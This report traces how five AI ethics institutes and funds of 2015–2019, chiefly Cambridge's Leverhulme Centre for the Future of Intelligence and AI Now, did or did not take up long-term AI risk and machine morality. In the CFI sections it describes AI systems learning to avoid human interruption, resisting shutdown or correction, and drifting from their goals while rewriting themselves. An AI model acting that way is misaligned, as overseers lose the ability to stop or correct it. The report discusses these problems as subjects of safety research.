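# AI ethics institutes and funds of 2016–2019 and whether their mandates included long-term risk

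## The five bodies and the two questions asked of them

Between 2015 and 2019, universities and private donors set up research centres and grant funds to study the ethics and social effects of artificial intelligence (AI). This report covers five of them: the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), led from Cambridge; the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund (the Fund), anchored at MIT and Harvard; the AI Now Institute in New York; the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI); and Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. The founders all promised to study how AI affects people, but it is less clear what else they meant to study. The two questions for each body are whether its founders also meant to study the dangers of machines far more capable than those of the day, and whether they meant to study the morality of machines themselves.

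CFI came first. In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) announced a ten-year grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, for a proposal he had helped develop at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Stephen Hawking spoke at the opening ten months later, and his speech is in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*.

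Omidyar Network and the other donors announced the Fund in January 2017 (Omidyar Network, 2017). Unlike the rest, it mainly gave money to others. Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022), in *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report*, counted about $23 million in awards to 39 grantees. Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google founded AI Now (NYU Tandon, *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*). According to Adams's *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, HAI grew out of a university-wide planning exercise. Oxford's institute came with a gift from Stephen Schwarzman, head of the investment firm Blackstone (University of Oxford, *University announces unprecedented investment in the Humanities*).

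| Body | Announced and opened | Host | Founders or first directors | Donors and sum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | Announced 3 December 2015; opened 19 October 2016 | University of Cambridge, with Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley | Huw Price, director; Zoubin Ghahramani, deputy director | Leverhulme Trust: £10 million over ten years | Ó hÉigeartaigh; University of Cambridge |
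| The Fund | Announced 10 January 2017; active until 2022 | MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center; The Miami Foundation held the money | The donors and the two host centres; Tim Hwang, director | Reid Hoffman $10 million, Omidyar Network $10 million, Knight Foundation $5 million, Hewlett Foundation $1 million, Jim Pallotta $1 million | Omidyar Network; Etulain and colleagues |
| AI Now | Launched 15 November 2017 | New York University | Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker | Several foundations; no sum given at the launch | NYU Tandon |
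| HAI | Planning began in 2017; launched 18 March 2019 | Stanford University | Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy | Donors and sum not given at the launch | Adams |
| Institute for Ethics in AI | Announced June 2019, as a planned institute | University of Oxford, Faculty of Philosophy | None named in 2019; John Tasioulas later became the first director | Stephen Schwarzman: £150 million for a whole humanities centre | University of Oxford |

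Only part of Oxford's £150 million was for AI ethics, so it cannot be compared directly with Leverhulme's £10 million. Schwarzman gave the money for a building to bring together seven humanities subjects, from English to theology, with a new library, a 500-seat concert hall and a 250-seat auditorium. The institute is one part of the project. The University of Oxford did not say how much of the gift would go to the institute, and it planned to seek further donations for the building and its programmes.

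The other sums are also uncertain. Pledges to the Fund add up to $27 million, but Etulain and colleagues say it raised $26 million. Their list of donors omits Pallotta, an investor who had pledged $1 million, which would explain the difference. Separate grants funded AI Now, including $250,000 from the Ford Foundation in October 2017.

The five bodies had ties to one another as they developed. In July 2017 Data & Society (2017), a research institute with a grant from the Fund, named the eight other recipients, including AI Now and CFI. Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, pledged $10 million to the Fund and two years later chaired HAI's advisory council. Crawford spoke at HAI's opening symposium.

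### Long-term risk and machine morality

Long-term risk is the risk that AI much more capable than that of 2016–2019 might cause harm on the scale of a civilisation or species. It includes existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Much of the worry concerns superintelligence, a machine intelligence that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Present harms are those that people suffer from AI systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and worse working conditions. Some subjects are hard to classify. Ó hÉigeartaigh counted lethal autonomous weapons among the near-term challenges, though a war fought with them might do damage on a very large scale.

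Seth Baum's research on superintelligence is clearly work on long-term risk. Baum, a risk analyst, won one of the awards announced in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. He planned to model how people might build a superintelligence, using fault trees and influence diagrams. A fault tree starts from an outcome, here a dangerous superintelligence, and works back through the combinations of events that would have to occur first. An analyst who can estimate the probability of each event can then calculate the probability of the outcome. An influence diagram adds the decisions people could make along the way, such as a government requiring researchers to build in safety measures, so that the analyst can estimate how much each decision would help. Baum admitted to deep uncertainty about this but thought that existing methods could still make progress.

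Machine morality covers two questions: whether machines can or should make moral decisions, and whether a machine could itself have moral standing, so that people could wrong it. The organisers of a conference announced in The Kurzweil Library's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* asked both whether it is possible or desirable to build moral principles into AI systems and whether such systems are potential objects of moral concern.

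Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Duke University, worked on the first of these in a $200,000 project described in the Future of Life Institute's *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence*. His team observed that most AI systems choose by consequences alone, while people also weigh rights, promises, family roles and motives. They planned to find the features that matter by reading moral philosophy, surveying people and applying machine learning to their judgments, and then to use game theory and social choice theory (the mathematics of combining many people's preferences) to weigh features that conflict. Bass Connections' *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence* lists among the results a 2018 paper on adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to human values. A kidney exchange matches patients whose own willing donors are incompatible with them, which requires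 deciding which patients get priority.

AI ethics and long-term risk overlap in value alignment, which means giving an AI system goals whose pursuit turns out well by human values. Conitzer's hope that his work would one day make very advanced systems act ethically concerns long-term risk. But neither subject contains the other. An algorithm for allocating kidneys raises moral questions that don't involve superintelligence, and someone can fear a superintelligence without caring whether it has moral standing.

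### The situation around 2015

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), had published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The book argues that machines may one day exceed human ability in nearly every field, and that high intelligence does not guarantee humane goals, since a system can be very good at pursuing almost any goal. Whatever its goal, a capable system would have reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, because both make success more likely. Bostrom concluded that the first superintelligence could well mean existential catastrophe unless its makers had already solved the problem of control. Critics can dispute several steps of this argument; for instance, if machines improve slowly, people may have time to notice and correct bad goals in weaker systems first.

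In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston group founded the year before, held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, helped to pay for it, and the organisers kept the press out. According to the programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), one long session was devoted to superintelligence, under the title "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with Bostrom and Elon Musk among the speakers. Other sessions dealt with jobs, how and when human-level AI might come, and the law for autonomous systems, including who should pay when a self-driving car kills someone. Price, Bostrom, Stuart Russell and Murray Shanahan all attended, and eleven months later they were the leading names at CFI's four universities.

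Musk promised $10 million for research within days of the conference. CSER (2015), which he advised, reported that most of it would go to technical work on AI and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. According to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, Musk said he was giving the money because leading AI researchers were themselves calling safety important. Nearly 300 applicants applied, and in July the Future of Life Institute chose 37 teams to share about $7 million (its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later gives the figure as $6.5 million).

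Only part of that money came from Musk, whose gift allowed $6 million for this round at $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a programme on global catastrophic risks, judged that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded, so it added $1,186,000. Its staff thought it was too early to know which lines of research would prove useful, and they welcomed the range of projects. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon worked on systems that explain their decisions, Heather Roff on human control of weapons, and Michael Webb at Stanford on the economics of AI. Still, more than a fifth of the round, $1.5 million, was for a single research centre under Bostrom. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes the grant as £1 million for FHI and CSER together.

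A small group of philosophers and computer scientists had already built up a field they called machine ethics in the 2000s. In 2006, the philosopher James Moor sorted machines into four kinds by the role ethics plays in how they work. The first kind merely has ethical effects. The second is safe or honest because its designers made it so, like a cash machine that must count correctly. The third would represent moral considerations and reason with them, which is what Conitzer later tried to build. The fourth would be a full moral agent, like an adult human. In 2009, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen published *Moral Machines*, a book on how engineers might teach robots right from wrong.

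Moor and Wallach both went to Puerto Rico, and Wallach later won $180,000 from the 2015 programme. The grant paid for the workshops behind The Hastings Center's *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of Autonomous Machines*, on whether engineers can design machines to take morally significant actions. Wallach complained that people working on parts of this problem often did not know of one another. The programme's donors were therefore funding work on both long-term risk and machine morality before any of the five bodies existed.

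### How to read a mandate

A body's mandate is what its founders and donors set it up to do. The evidence for it is the body's founding texts, funding terms, first funded projects and first appointments. Appointments are included because the first people appointed choose much of the body's later work.

Founding texts are the easiest sources to find and to overinterpret. They are often press releases, and their wording tends to be broad. HAI's mission was to advance AI research, education, policy and practice "to improve the human condition", which excludes very little. The Fund's donors listed questions that it "might address", without committing themselves to any of them.

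Funding terms can be just as loose, or extremely tight. Leverhulme had called for "bold, disruptive thinking" in general. The Ford Foundation paid for one post at AI Now, an associate to guide research on civil rights, and in 2019 gave another $250,000 for policy research on rights and liberties. Only the terms from the early years count as evidence here. The AI Now Institute today takes no corporate money and says its funding is generally not earmarked, but InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups and their donors, lists Microsoft Research and DeepMind among the institute's past supporters.

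Funded projects are better evidence than written statements because they show what an institute paid for. By its launch, HAI had supported roughly 55 research teams, on subjects ranging from refugee resettlement to hospital intensive care. But a first round of funding depends on who applies and which researchers the university already has. Appointments are also limited evidence. HAI's first distinguished fellows included Russell, who warns of long-term risk, and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has been scornful of such warnings, so those two appointments don't show what HAI would fund.

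These records can disagree because different people write them, at different times and for different readers. AI Now is a small example. *AI Now 2017 Report* (Crawford, Whittaker and colleagues, 2017) lists four subjects for the institute: labour and automation, bias and inclusion, rights and liberties, and safety and critical infrastructure. The MacArthur Foundation, describing the AI Now symposium it supported that July, named only the first three. "Safety" could also mean preventing either a power grid failure or a machine beyond anyone's control, so one has to look at the work that followed to tell which was meant.

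### The level of inclusion

The level of inclusion is a five-step scale for how far a body took up a subject. The scale was made for this report, and none of the five bodies used it. Each body gets separate levels for long-term risk and machine morality.

1. *A stated purpose*: the founders or donors named the subject as something the body was there to study.
2. *A funded project*: the body paid for work on the subject, whether or not the founders had mentioned it.
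3. *A topic of individual staff*: people at the body wrote or spoke about the subject, but it had no project of its own.
4. *Absent*: the subject appears in none of the four kinds of record, nor in the work of the staff.
5. *Argued against*: the body, or its leaders speaking for it, held that the subject deserved less attention, for instance because concern about superintelligence draws attention and money away from present harms.

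The Northgate Centre for AI and Society is an invented example. Its founders promise to study AI in the workplace and the courts, and its donor pays for five posts in economics and law. In its first year, the centre funds a study of whether a hospital should let software decide who gets a bed. One of its lawyers also writes two unfunded articles on treaties to restrain superintelligence. Machine morality is therefore a funded project at Northgate, while long-term risk is a topic pursued by individual staff.

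If the centre gave the lawyer a grant, long-term risk would move up one level. If the director published a report in the centre's name that called superintelligence a distraction, the level would be "argued against", since an official position outweighs one employee's interest. If the founders had put long-term risk in the charter but never funded any work on it, it would count as a stated purpose, with a note that no funding followed. The scale treats a $10,000 project the same as a $1 million one, so the report has to list the sums beside the level wherever they are known.

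## Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence: long-term safety within a wider remit

CFI began as an entry in an open competition. In *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015* (2015), the Leverhulme Trust offered to fund new research centres at British universities, with up to £10 million for each over ten years. The Trust left the subject open but asked for a topic that mattered to contemporary societies and a mix of disciplines. It also mentioned its reputation for supporting research that was "perhaps somewhat higher risk". Each university could lead only one bid, so research groups first had to win selection within their own university.

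The Trust also wanted something new. A blogger who helped to run one university's internal contest complained, in Fundermental's *picking winners* (2015), that it was asking for the Holy Grail, a realistic plan for a centre with no equivalent anywhere in the world. The demand for novelty was awkward for proposals for a centre on superintelligence, because FHI in Oxford and CSER in Cambridge were already studying it. This may have led the Cambridge applicants to choose a wider remit, though they did not give it as a reason when they announced the centre.

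### The Cambridge bid

The Cambridge bid was led by Huw Price, a philosopher who had co-founded CSER, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its executive director. Ó hÉigeartaigh had previously led research programmes at FHI, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*. The bid therefore came from people who already worked on existential risk. They developed it with Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH), and Trinity College, Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures* credits CSER and CRASSH equally, with "pivotal roles" in the proposal. CSER brought the concern with advanced AI, while CRASSH had experience of bringing scholars from many fields together. Price said that a bid across four universities would have been impossible without CRASSH.

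CFI was one of four centres the Trust chose in this first round, alongside centres for forensic science at Dundee, the design of new materials at Liverpool, and climate change mitigation at Sheffield. The Leverhulme Trust (2016) announced that CFI would develop a new research field "on the long-term impacts of artificial intelligence". "Impacts" can be good or bad, so this is weaker than a promise to study catastrophe, but the Trust clearly knew it was funding research into the distant future of AI.

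Cambridge led the centre with three partners, which the founders called spokes. Nick Bostrom headed the one at Oxford, the computer scientist Stuart Russell the one at Berkeley, and Murray Shanahan, who works on AI and robotics, the one at Imperial College London. In the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015), Bostrom said the grant would let FHI "significantly further scale up our own research". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) described CFI as a stand-alone centre that would collaborate extensively with CSER.

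### Two announcements of the same centre

In December 2015 the founders described CFI differently to two audiences. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote a notice for the website of the Future of Life Institute, where many readers already cared about AI safety. He said the centre would have "the long-term safe and beneficial development of AI at its core", with a broader remit than CSER's focus on catastrophic AI risk and superintelligence. He promised about ten new postdoctoral posts and pointed readers to vacancies at FHI, CSER and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that works on the control of very advanced AI. He thought one of the most important things CFI could do was to give talented people the prospect of lasting careers in the field, which ten years of guaranteed funding would help it do.

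*The future of intelligence*, the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering's version of the university's press release, was written for a general audience. It describes the centre's task as exploring the opportunities and challenges of AI, "both short and long term". This gives the near term equal weight, whereas Ó hÉigeartaigh had presented near-term subjects such as autonomous weapons as additions to a long-term core.

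The difference is mostly in emphasis. The press release opens with the prospect that AI could reach human level within the century and that machines might then become much more intelligent than people. It quotes Russell, who called this potentially "the biggest event in human history", and Hawking, who thought it would probably be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. It also quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying that CFI would build on CSER's work on the risks of high-level AI and "place those concerns in a broader context".

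The founders argued that nobody could say when machines would match human intelligence, but that some researchers expected it within the century. They thought the consequences would be so large, for good or ill, that they were worth studying despite great uncertainty, and hardly anyone was doing so. Price said that people had "barely begun to consider its ramifications". A sceptic could reply that researchers in 2015 had little idea what such machines would be like, so much of their work might prove irrelevant. The centre's wider remit partly hedged against this, because a study of how to regulate autonomous weapons would be useful even if human-level AI never came.

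On the scale of inclusion, long-term risk was therefore a stated purpose of CFI. A founder had put long-term safety at its core, the university had promised to study both the short and the long term, and the donor had also referred to the long term.

### The opening and the choice of director

Ó hÉigeartaigh had written that the first priority was to hire an executive director, who would be very influential. By the launch in October 2016, Stephen Cave had the post. The Long and Short's *'Every aspect of our lives will be transformed'* (2016) introduced him as a writer, philosopher and former diplomat. Unlike Bostrom or Russell, he had not come from AI safety research, though he later wrote a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh on near-term and long-term concerns about AI. His appointment fitted the wider remit better than the narrower one, but it doesn't show how he would divide the money.

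CFI's founders wanted the centre to address both the dangers of AI that is too powerful and the dangers of relying on AI that is too weak, and speakers at its launch raised both. Hawking warned that AI could one day "develop a will of its own" that conflicts with ours, but he also listed autonomous weapons, economic disruption and new ways for the few to oppress the many. Margaret Boden, a pioneer of the philosophy of AI who sat on the centre's advisory panel, was more concerned about AI's limitations, which she thought presented "grave dangers given uncritical use". For example, a hospital that trusts a poor diagnostic program may harm patients.

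### The first projects

CFI opened with seven projects planned over three years. The Long and Short named four of them and Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility* named six, and together the two lists make seven:

- Value alignment
- Agents and persons
- Autonomous weapons and how to regulate them
- Responsible innovation and policy
- Trust and transparency
- Kinds of intelligence
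- Science, value and the future of intelligence

Two of these, value alignment and agents and persons, dealt directly with machines much more capable than those of the day. The summaries in CFI's *Completed Projects* show that several others touched on them. The researchers on policy and responsible innovation hoped that industry would develop a "safety and benefits" culture, and took encouragement from the open letter from the Puerto Rico conference. Those on autonomous weapons were interested in regulation, but also noted that military uses gave governments a strong incentive to develop high-level AI. An arms race might therefore bring long-term dangers nearer, which makes the subject less purely near-term than Ó hÉigeartaigh's notice suggests.

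The remaining projects were further from long-term risk. The philosophers of science examined the value judgments hidden in research on intelligence, such as the choice of what to count as intelligent. The researchers on kinds of intelligence compared machines with humans and other animals. The list of projects soon grew, and Price's undated *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, written after the launch, lists ten, including work on democracy and on the stories people tell about AI. Most of the ten employed at least one postdoctoral researcher.

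So long-term safety was less dominant in practice than the word "core" implied. It was the main subject of perhaps two projects in seven, and that share fell as CFI added more projects.

### The value alignment project

The project took its name from Russell's phrase "the value alignment problem". CFI assigned two teams, one at FHI and one at Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, to design methods that would stop AI systems from inadvertently acting against human values. The concern was that designers would give a machine the wrong instructions and it would follow them exactly.

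FHI's work drew on machine learning, decision theory and analytic philosophy. CFI gave two examples of this work, both involving reinforcement learning, in which a system (the agent) tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually learns which actions earn the most.

In the first example, researchers try to make the agent *interruptible*, so that it does not resist when people shut it down. An ordinary agent can learn to resist without anyone intending it. For example, a warehouse robot might earn one point for each box it delivers and have a choice of two routes. The short route allows ten deliveries an hour, but a supervisor there has to halt the robot about half the time because people are walking through, so it averages five points an hour. The long route allows only seven deliveries, but nobody halts the robot on it, so it earns all seven points. The robot will therefore learn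 to take the long route, where the supervisor can't stop it, even though it has no goal of escaping control.

To prevent this, the designers can change how the robot learns so that it values each route as if nobody would halt it. The short route is then worth ten points and the other seven, so the robot keeps passing the supervisor. This removes one incentive to avoid interruption, but someone still has to notice that the robot is doing harm and press the button in time. A much more capable system might also work out what the button does by reasoning, rather than by learning from past interruptions.

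In the second example, the agent is *active*, meaning that it loses points whenever it observes its reward. Ordinary agents see their reward after every action without losing any points. This is unrealistic when the reward comes from a person's judgment, since people have little time to give it. Suppose that the agent loses two points by asking a person which of two methods is better, and that knowing the answer would gain it one point on every later job. It should ask if a hundred jobs remain, but guess if only one does. Such an agent has to learn when human advice is worth having, which would matter more as people delegate larger tasks to machines.

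The teams in charge had superintelligence in mind, although neither example requires it and a company could use both methods on existing robots. The Oxford Martin School described FHI as the world's largest institute working on the prospect of smarter-than-human AI, and CFI itself linked the project to long-term safety through its work on self-improving machines. CFI therefore also had a funded project on long-term risk, though its project descriptions don't give amounts.

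### Agents and Persons

The Agents and Persons project was more philosophical, and it is the main evidence of work on machine morality at CFI. According to CFI's *Agents and Persons*, the researchers wanted to explore the nature and future of AI agency and personhood, and the effect on people's sense of what it means to be a person. Price worked on the project with Karina Vold, a philosopher who was a research fellow at the centre from 2017 to 2020. The project had four strands.

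*Models of agency* was about familiar non-human agents, such as corporations and nations. A corporation can own property, sign contracts and follow a plan that none of its employees would have chosen alone. Lawyers and economists have long experience of restraining such agents, and some of it might apply to machines. The researchers also wanted to know where the comparison fails. For instance, a corporation always depends on people to carry out its decisions, while a machine might not.

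*AI and human personhood* assumed for the sake of argument that AI would never be more than a tool, and asked how it would affect people's sense of themselves. In the short term, the question concerns work, since many people partly define themselves by what they can do. In the longer term, it concerns agency and wellbeing. Someone who lets a machine make nearly all his decisions may be healthier and richer as a result, but still feel that he is no longer leading his own life.

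*Goal stability in self-improving AI* was the strand closest to existential risk. It concerned whether anyone can reliably predict that an AI advanced enough to rewrite its own software will keep its basic goals. There is reason to expect it to try. An AI that wants to cure diseases will expect fewer cures from a future version of itself that wants something else, so by its present goals the change would be a mistake. Bostrom made an argument of this kind in *Superintelligence*. But an AI that tries to keep its goals may still fail. It might introduce an error, as human programmers do. Or it might come to understand the world in a new way that leaves an old goal without a clear meaning. For example, an AI told to protect "people" might later have to decide whether a simulated mind is a person.

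CFI linked this strand to value alignment, because solving alignment is of little use if the machine loses its good goals at the next rewrite. It also linked the strand to an old puzzle about deliberation. A man choosing between two jobs can't decide by predicting which one he will take, because the prediction depends on the choice he hasn't made yet. Some philosophers conclude that an agent cannot properly predict its own action while still deliberating about it. If they are right, even an honest AI that is considering changes to its goals might be unable to reliably tell its designers what it will decide.

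### Tools or moral agents?

The remaining strand, *Tools or persons?*, takes up both halves of machine morality. On moral standing, the researchers asked whether AIs will always be tools or whether some will be persons in the philosophers' sense, with interests and rights of their own. On safety, they allowed that people might find tools easier to control, but suggested that a machine built to be a moral agent "might do a better job of looking after our interests", and its own interests too.

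The suggestion is attractive because a tool serves whoever is using it and follows a badly worded instruction as readily as a good one. An infusion pump, for example, will carry out a doctor's order for a dose that looks dangerous, which a good nurse would question. A machine that understood why people's interests matter could refuse to help a criminal, and could notice when an instruction would cause harm that its user had not foreseen.

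The most serious objection is that a moral agent built with the wrong values will act on them and may regard attempts to correct it as wrong, whereas people who give a tool the wrong goals can in principle switch it off and try again. The objection is even stronger if the machine has interests of its own. Morality as most philosophers understand it is impartial, so a machine that reasoned well might conclude that human interests should sometimes give way to those of machines, especially if there were a great many machines. Its makers would also have obligations to it, and switching it off could become a moral problem just when safety required it.

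Defenders of the suggestion can reply that this comparison assumes people will be able to control the tools. That may be false for a much more capable machine, because Bostrom's argument about the off switch would apply to a supposed tool as soon as it pursued goals with any independence. If control fails, people are better off with a machine that cares about them. The two approaches can also be combined. Russell has proposed making machines uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to ask and to accept correction. A moral agent could be humble in the same way, as a good person in a new job usually is.

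The objection seems stronger than the reply while people can still control what they build, because control lets them recover from errors, and a premature experiment with moral agents might take that control away. The reply gets stronger as machines become more capable, but it doesn't make the suggestion an alternative to solving the alignment problem. Before anyone could rely on a machine's moral judgment, they would need a way to tell good values from a good imitation of them, which is one of the hardest parts of that problem.

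Machine morality counts as a funded project at CFI, on both of its questions. It does not count as a stated purpose, because the founders had promised only in general terms to study the philosophical questions that AI raises. The 2015 announcements gave no indication that the centre would study whether machines might have rights.

### From projects to programmes

By September 2025 CFI had moved both the value alignment project and Agents and Persons to its list of completed projects. The same list includes the projects on democracy, autonomous weapons and the ethics of enhancing human intelligence, so work on nearer problems had ended too. Research projects usually end after a few years, when the money runs out and the postdoctoral researchers leave, so these completions don't mean that the centre had turned away from the long term. Whether other projects replaced them matters more.

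CFI later grouped its research into five programmes. One continued the early project on kinds of intelligence. Another, AI: Trust and Society, covered the effects of AI "on society today", including fairness and accountability, and so dealt with present harms. AI: Narratives and Justice covered how different cultures imagine AI and how this affects diversity and social justice. According to CFI, the Templeton World Charity Foundation and the AI company DeepMind jointly funded part of this programme, a study of stories about AI around the world. AI: Innovation and Praxis was about how people create AI and use it in creative work.

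The fifth programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility, took over the long-term work. Ó hÉigeartaigh directs it, and CFI runs it jointly with CSER. According to its website, the programme tries to make AI's effects over the long run safe and good for people, and its researchers ask how AI might have "long-lasting or extreme impacts on society". That is close to the definition of long-term risk used here, though an extreme impact could also be good.

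The work changed along with the organisation. The value alignment teams had designed learning methods for machines, whereas the newer programme works largely on foresight and government policy. Publications in AI: Futures and Responsibility's *Futures and foresight* include a 2022 survey by Clarke and Whittlestone of AI's potential long-term impacts and a 2024 paper that draws strategic lessons from simulation games about an AI race. Some of the programme's researchers are still close to the technical side. Ó hÉigeartaigh, for instance, co-wrote a 2023 paper on "predictable" AI. The group has also worked on immediate problems, such as the ethics of using AI against Covid-19.

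The subject has also changed. AI: Futures and Responsibility's *Research themes* describes the group's work as "now heavily focused" on powerful general-purpose AI systems and the companies and others developing them. These systems are far more capable than any that existed when CFI opened, so research on whether they could do extreme harm counts as work on long-term risk. But people already use them, so the line between near-term and long-term risk is less clear than it was in 2015.

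The two sides of CFI overlap in a project on the global politics of AI, which Kerry McInerney and Haydn Belfield lead jointly. According to CFI's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, the project belongs to both AI: Futures and Responsibility and AI: Narratives and Justice.

### The Institute for Technology and Humanity

In November 2023 Cambridge brought CFI and CSER into the new Institute for Technology and Humanity, along with the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, which develops AI technology itself. Cave became the institute's director. In the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, he said that researchers needed to think in advance about the worst cases of generative AI to avoid them.

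The university's descriptions of the centres imply a division of labour. Matthew Connelly, the director of CSER, talked about nuclear war and other ways the world might end. Dorian Peters, who spoke for CFI, talked about designing technology that supports people's wellbeing and autonomy, and mentioned colleagues who study everything from justice and discrimination to theories of mind. In 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity still divided the work in much the same way, assigning human extinction and the collapse of civilisation to CSER and "the nature, ethics and impact of artificial intelligence" to CFI. That phrase does not mention long-term safety, which CFI's founders had put at its core.

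Still, short descriptions leave a lot out, and the joint programme continues. On balance, long-term risk changed position within CFI more than it shrank. It was originally meant to be a concern of the whole centre, with technical research in Oxford and Berkeley, and became the subject of one programme that CFI shares with its sister centre in Cambridge. FHI closed in 2024, so the Oxford team that had helped to lead the alignment project no longer exists. The share of CFI's headings devoted to long-term risk fell somewhat, from about two projects in seven to one programme in five. These are crude measures because programmes vary in size, and without figures for staff and spending, outsiders cannot tell whether the amount of work also fell.

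### Law-following AI and the end of the grant

CFI has also taken up law-following AI, a newer approach to safe behaviour. It supported a workshop on the subject in Cambridge in August 2025 and co-hosted a second one, for about a hundred people, in June 2026. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* uses the term for AI agents that refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones, and also for the proposal that the law should require some agents to be like this. For example, if a shop owner tells an AI agent to raise profits, the agent might find that the easiest way is to fix prices with the agents of rival shops. The order is legal, but a law-following agent would not fix prices to carry it out.

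This is a kind of middle way between a tool and a moral agent. The machine has limits that its user can't remove, but it doesn't have to work out for itself what is right, because it can look to statutes and court decisions, which are public and which people can change. The questions in the Institute for Law & AI's *Workshop on Law-Following AI 2026* include which laws agents should follow, how strictly, and how an agent should judge whether an action is likely to be illegal. A lawful act can also be very harmful, particularly where technology has moved faster than legislation, so obedience to the law would cover only part of what Russell meant by value alignment. The organisers presented the idea mainly as a way to deploy AI safely in high-stakes work without losing legal accountability. That makes it relevant to both present harms and long-term risk, so it shouldn't be counted as evidence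 of concern about long-term risk alone.

The centre as a whole is still active, according to Mapping the Arts and Humanities' entry *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI)*, last updated in July 2026. The entry lists research on the abilities of large language models, on recommender systems, and on tools meant to explain the decisions of machine learning systems. CFI's researchers found that engineers mostly use these explanation tools to correct their own models, and that the explanations seldom reach the people affected by the decisions.

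Leverhulme's money, however, was for ten years, and CFI opened in October 2016. Ó hÉigeartaigh had hoped from the start to build longer-lasting funding on top of the grant. CFI has since attracted other donors and added master's courses, but neither the centre nor the Trust appears to have announced a replacement for the original £10 million. The Trust opened a new competition for ten-year centres in 2026. The University of Bath's *Selection process for Leverhulme Centenary Centres* (2026) shows that the Trust again wants bold proposals that may "establish or reshape a field of study", and that Bath may submit only one. If the same limit applies to Cambridge, a bid to continue CFI's work would have to compete with every other idea in the university, as the original bid did in 2015. It would also have to seem new, which is harder for a ten-year-old centre.

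## AI Now: deployed systems instead of superintelligence

CFI's founders centred their plans on long-term AI safety and added nearer-term subjects. Kate Crawford wanted researchers to begin with the systems that companies and governments were already using. She made her case in the New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* in June 2016, seventeen months before she and Meredith Whittaker launched AI Now. Musk, Bostrom and others had warned about the "singularity", the point at which machines become smarter than humans, and their warnings had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences. Crawford called this "hand-wringing" a distraction. She argued that engineers were already building sexism, racism and other kinds of discrimination into the software that sorts people into categories, and that this might be making inequality worse at work, at home and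 in the courts.

This is the distraction argument in its shortest form. It assumes that the present harms are serious and that concern about superintelligence takes attention and money that would otherwise go to addressing them. Crawford gave evidence mainly that the harms are serious. Her title points to a further claim, that the people who talked most about superintelligence were affluent white men, whom biased software was less likely to hurt. That could explain why they overlooked discrimination, but it has no bearing on whether they were right about superintelligence.

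### Compliance, design and thought experiments

Crawford returned to the subject in October 2016 in a *Nature* article with Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington. Crawford and Calo (2016) argued that researchers had no agreed way to assess AI's lasting effects on people, even though doctors, judges, banks and employers were relying on it. They cited the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who said that people fear computers will get too smart and take over, when the real problem is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". Margaret Boden gave a similar warning at CFI's launch that month, but there it was one concern among several, while Crawford and Calo thought it should change what the whole field studied.

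Crawford and Calo had some evidence that the errors fell on already disadvantaged people. In a 2013 study, Google searches for first names common among black people were 25% more likely to bring up advertisements for criminal-records searches. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that software judges used to predict reoffending wrongly flagged black defendants at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Crawford and Calo accepted that AI might also help to reduce human prejudice, but they complained that hardly anyone was checking its effects.

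Companies mostly responded to such problems with what the two authors call "deploy and comply". They released a product, followed the law and industry practice, and fixed whatever caused a scandal. Google, for example, adjusted its image recognition in 2015 after the system labelled a black couple as gorillas. Facebook made an exception to its rule against nude images of children after the public objected to its removal of a famous Vietnam War photograph. Such fixes can work quickly, but they come after the harm and leave companies fairly free to test AI on the public.

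Crawford and Calo also list under compliance Google's proposal for a "red button" that researchers could use to stop an AI system that seemed to be getting out of control. They cite a paper on interruptible agents by Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind. CFI later gave interruptible agents as an example of its work on value alignment. Crawford and Calo therefore treated long-term safety research as an ordinary precaution, presumably because a company had proposed to use it. This suggests that work inspired by fear of superintelligence can be hard to distinguish from work on existing machines.

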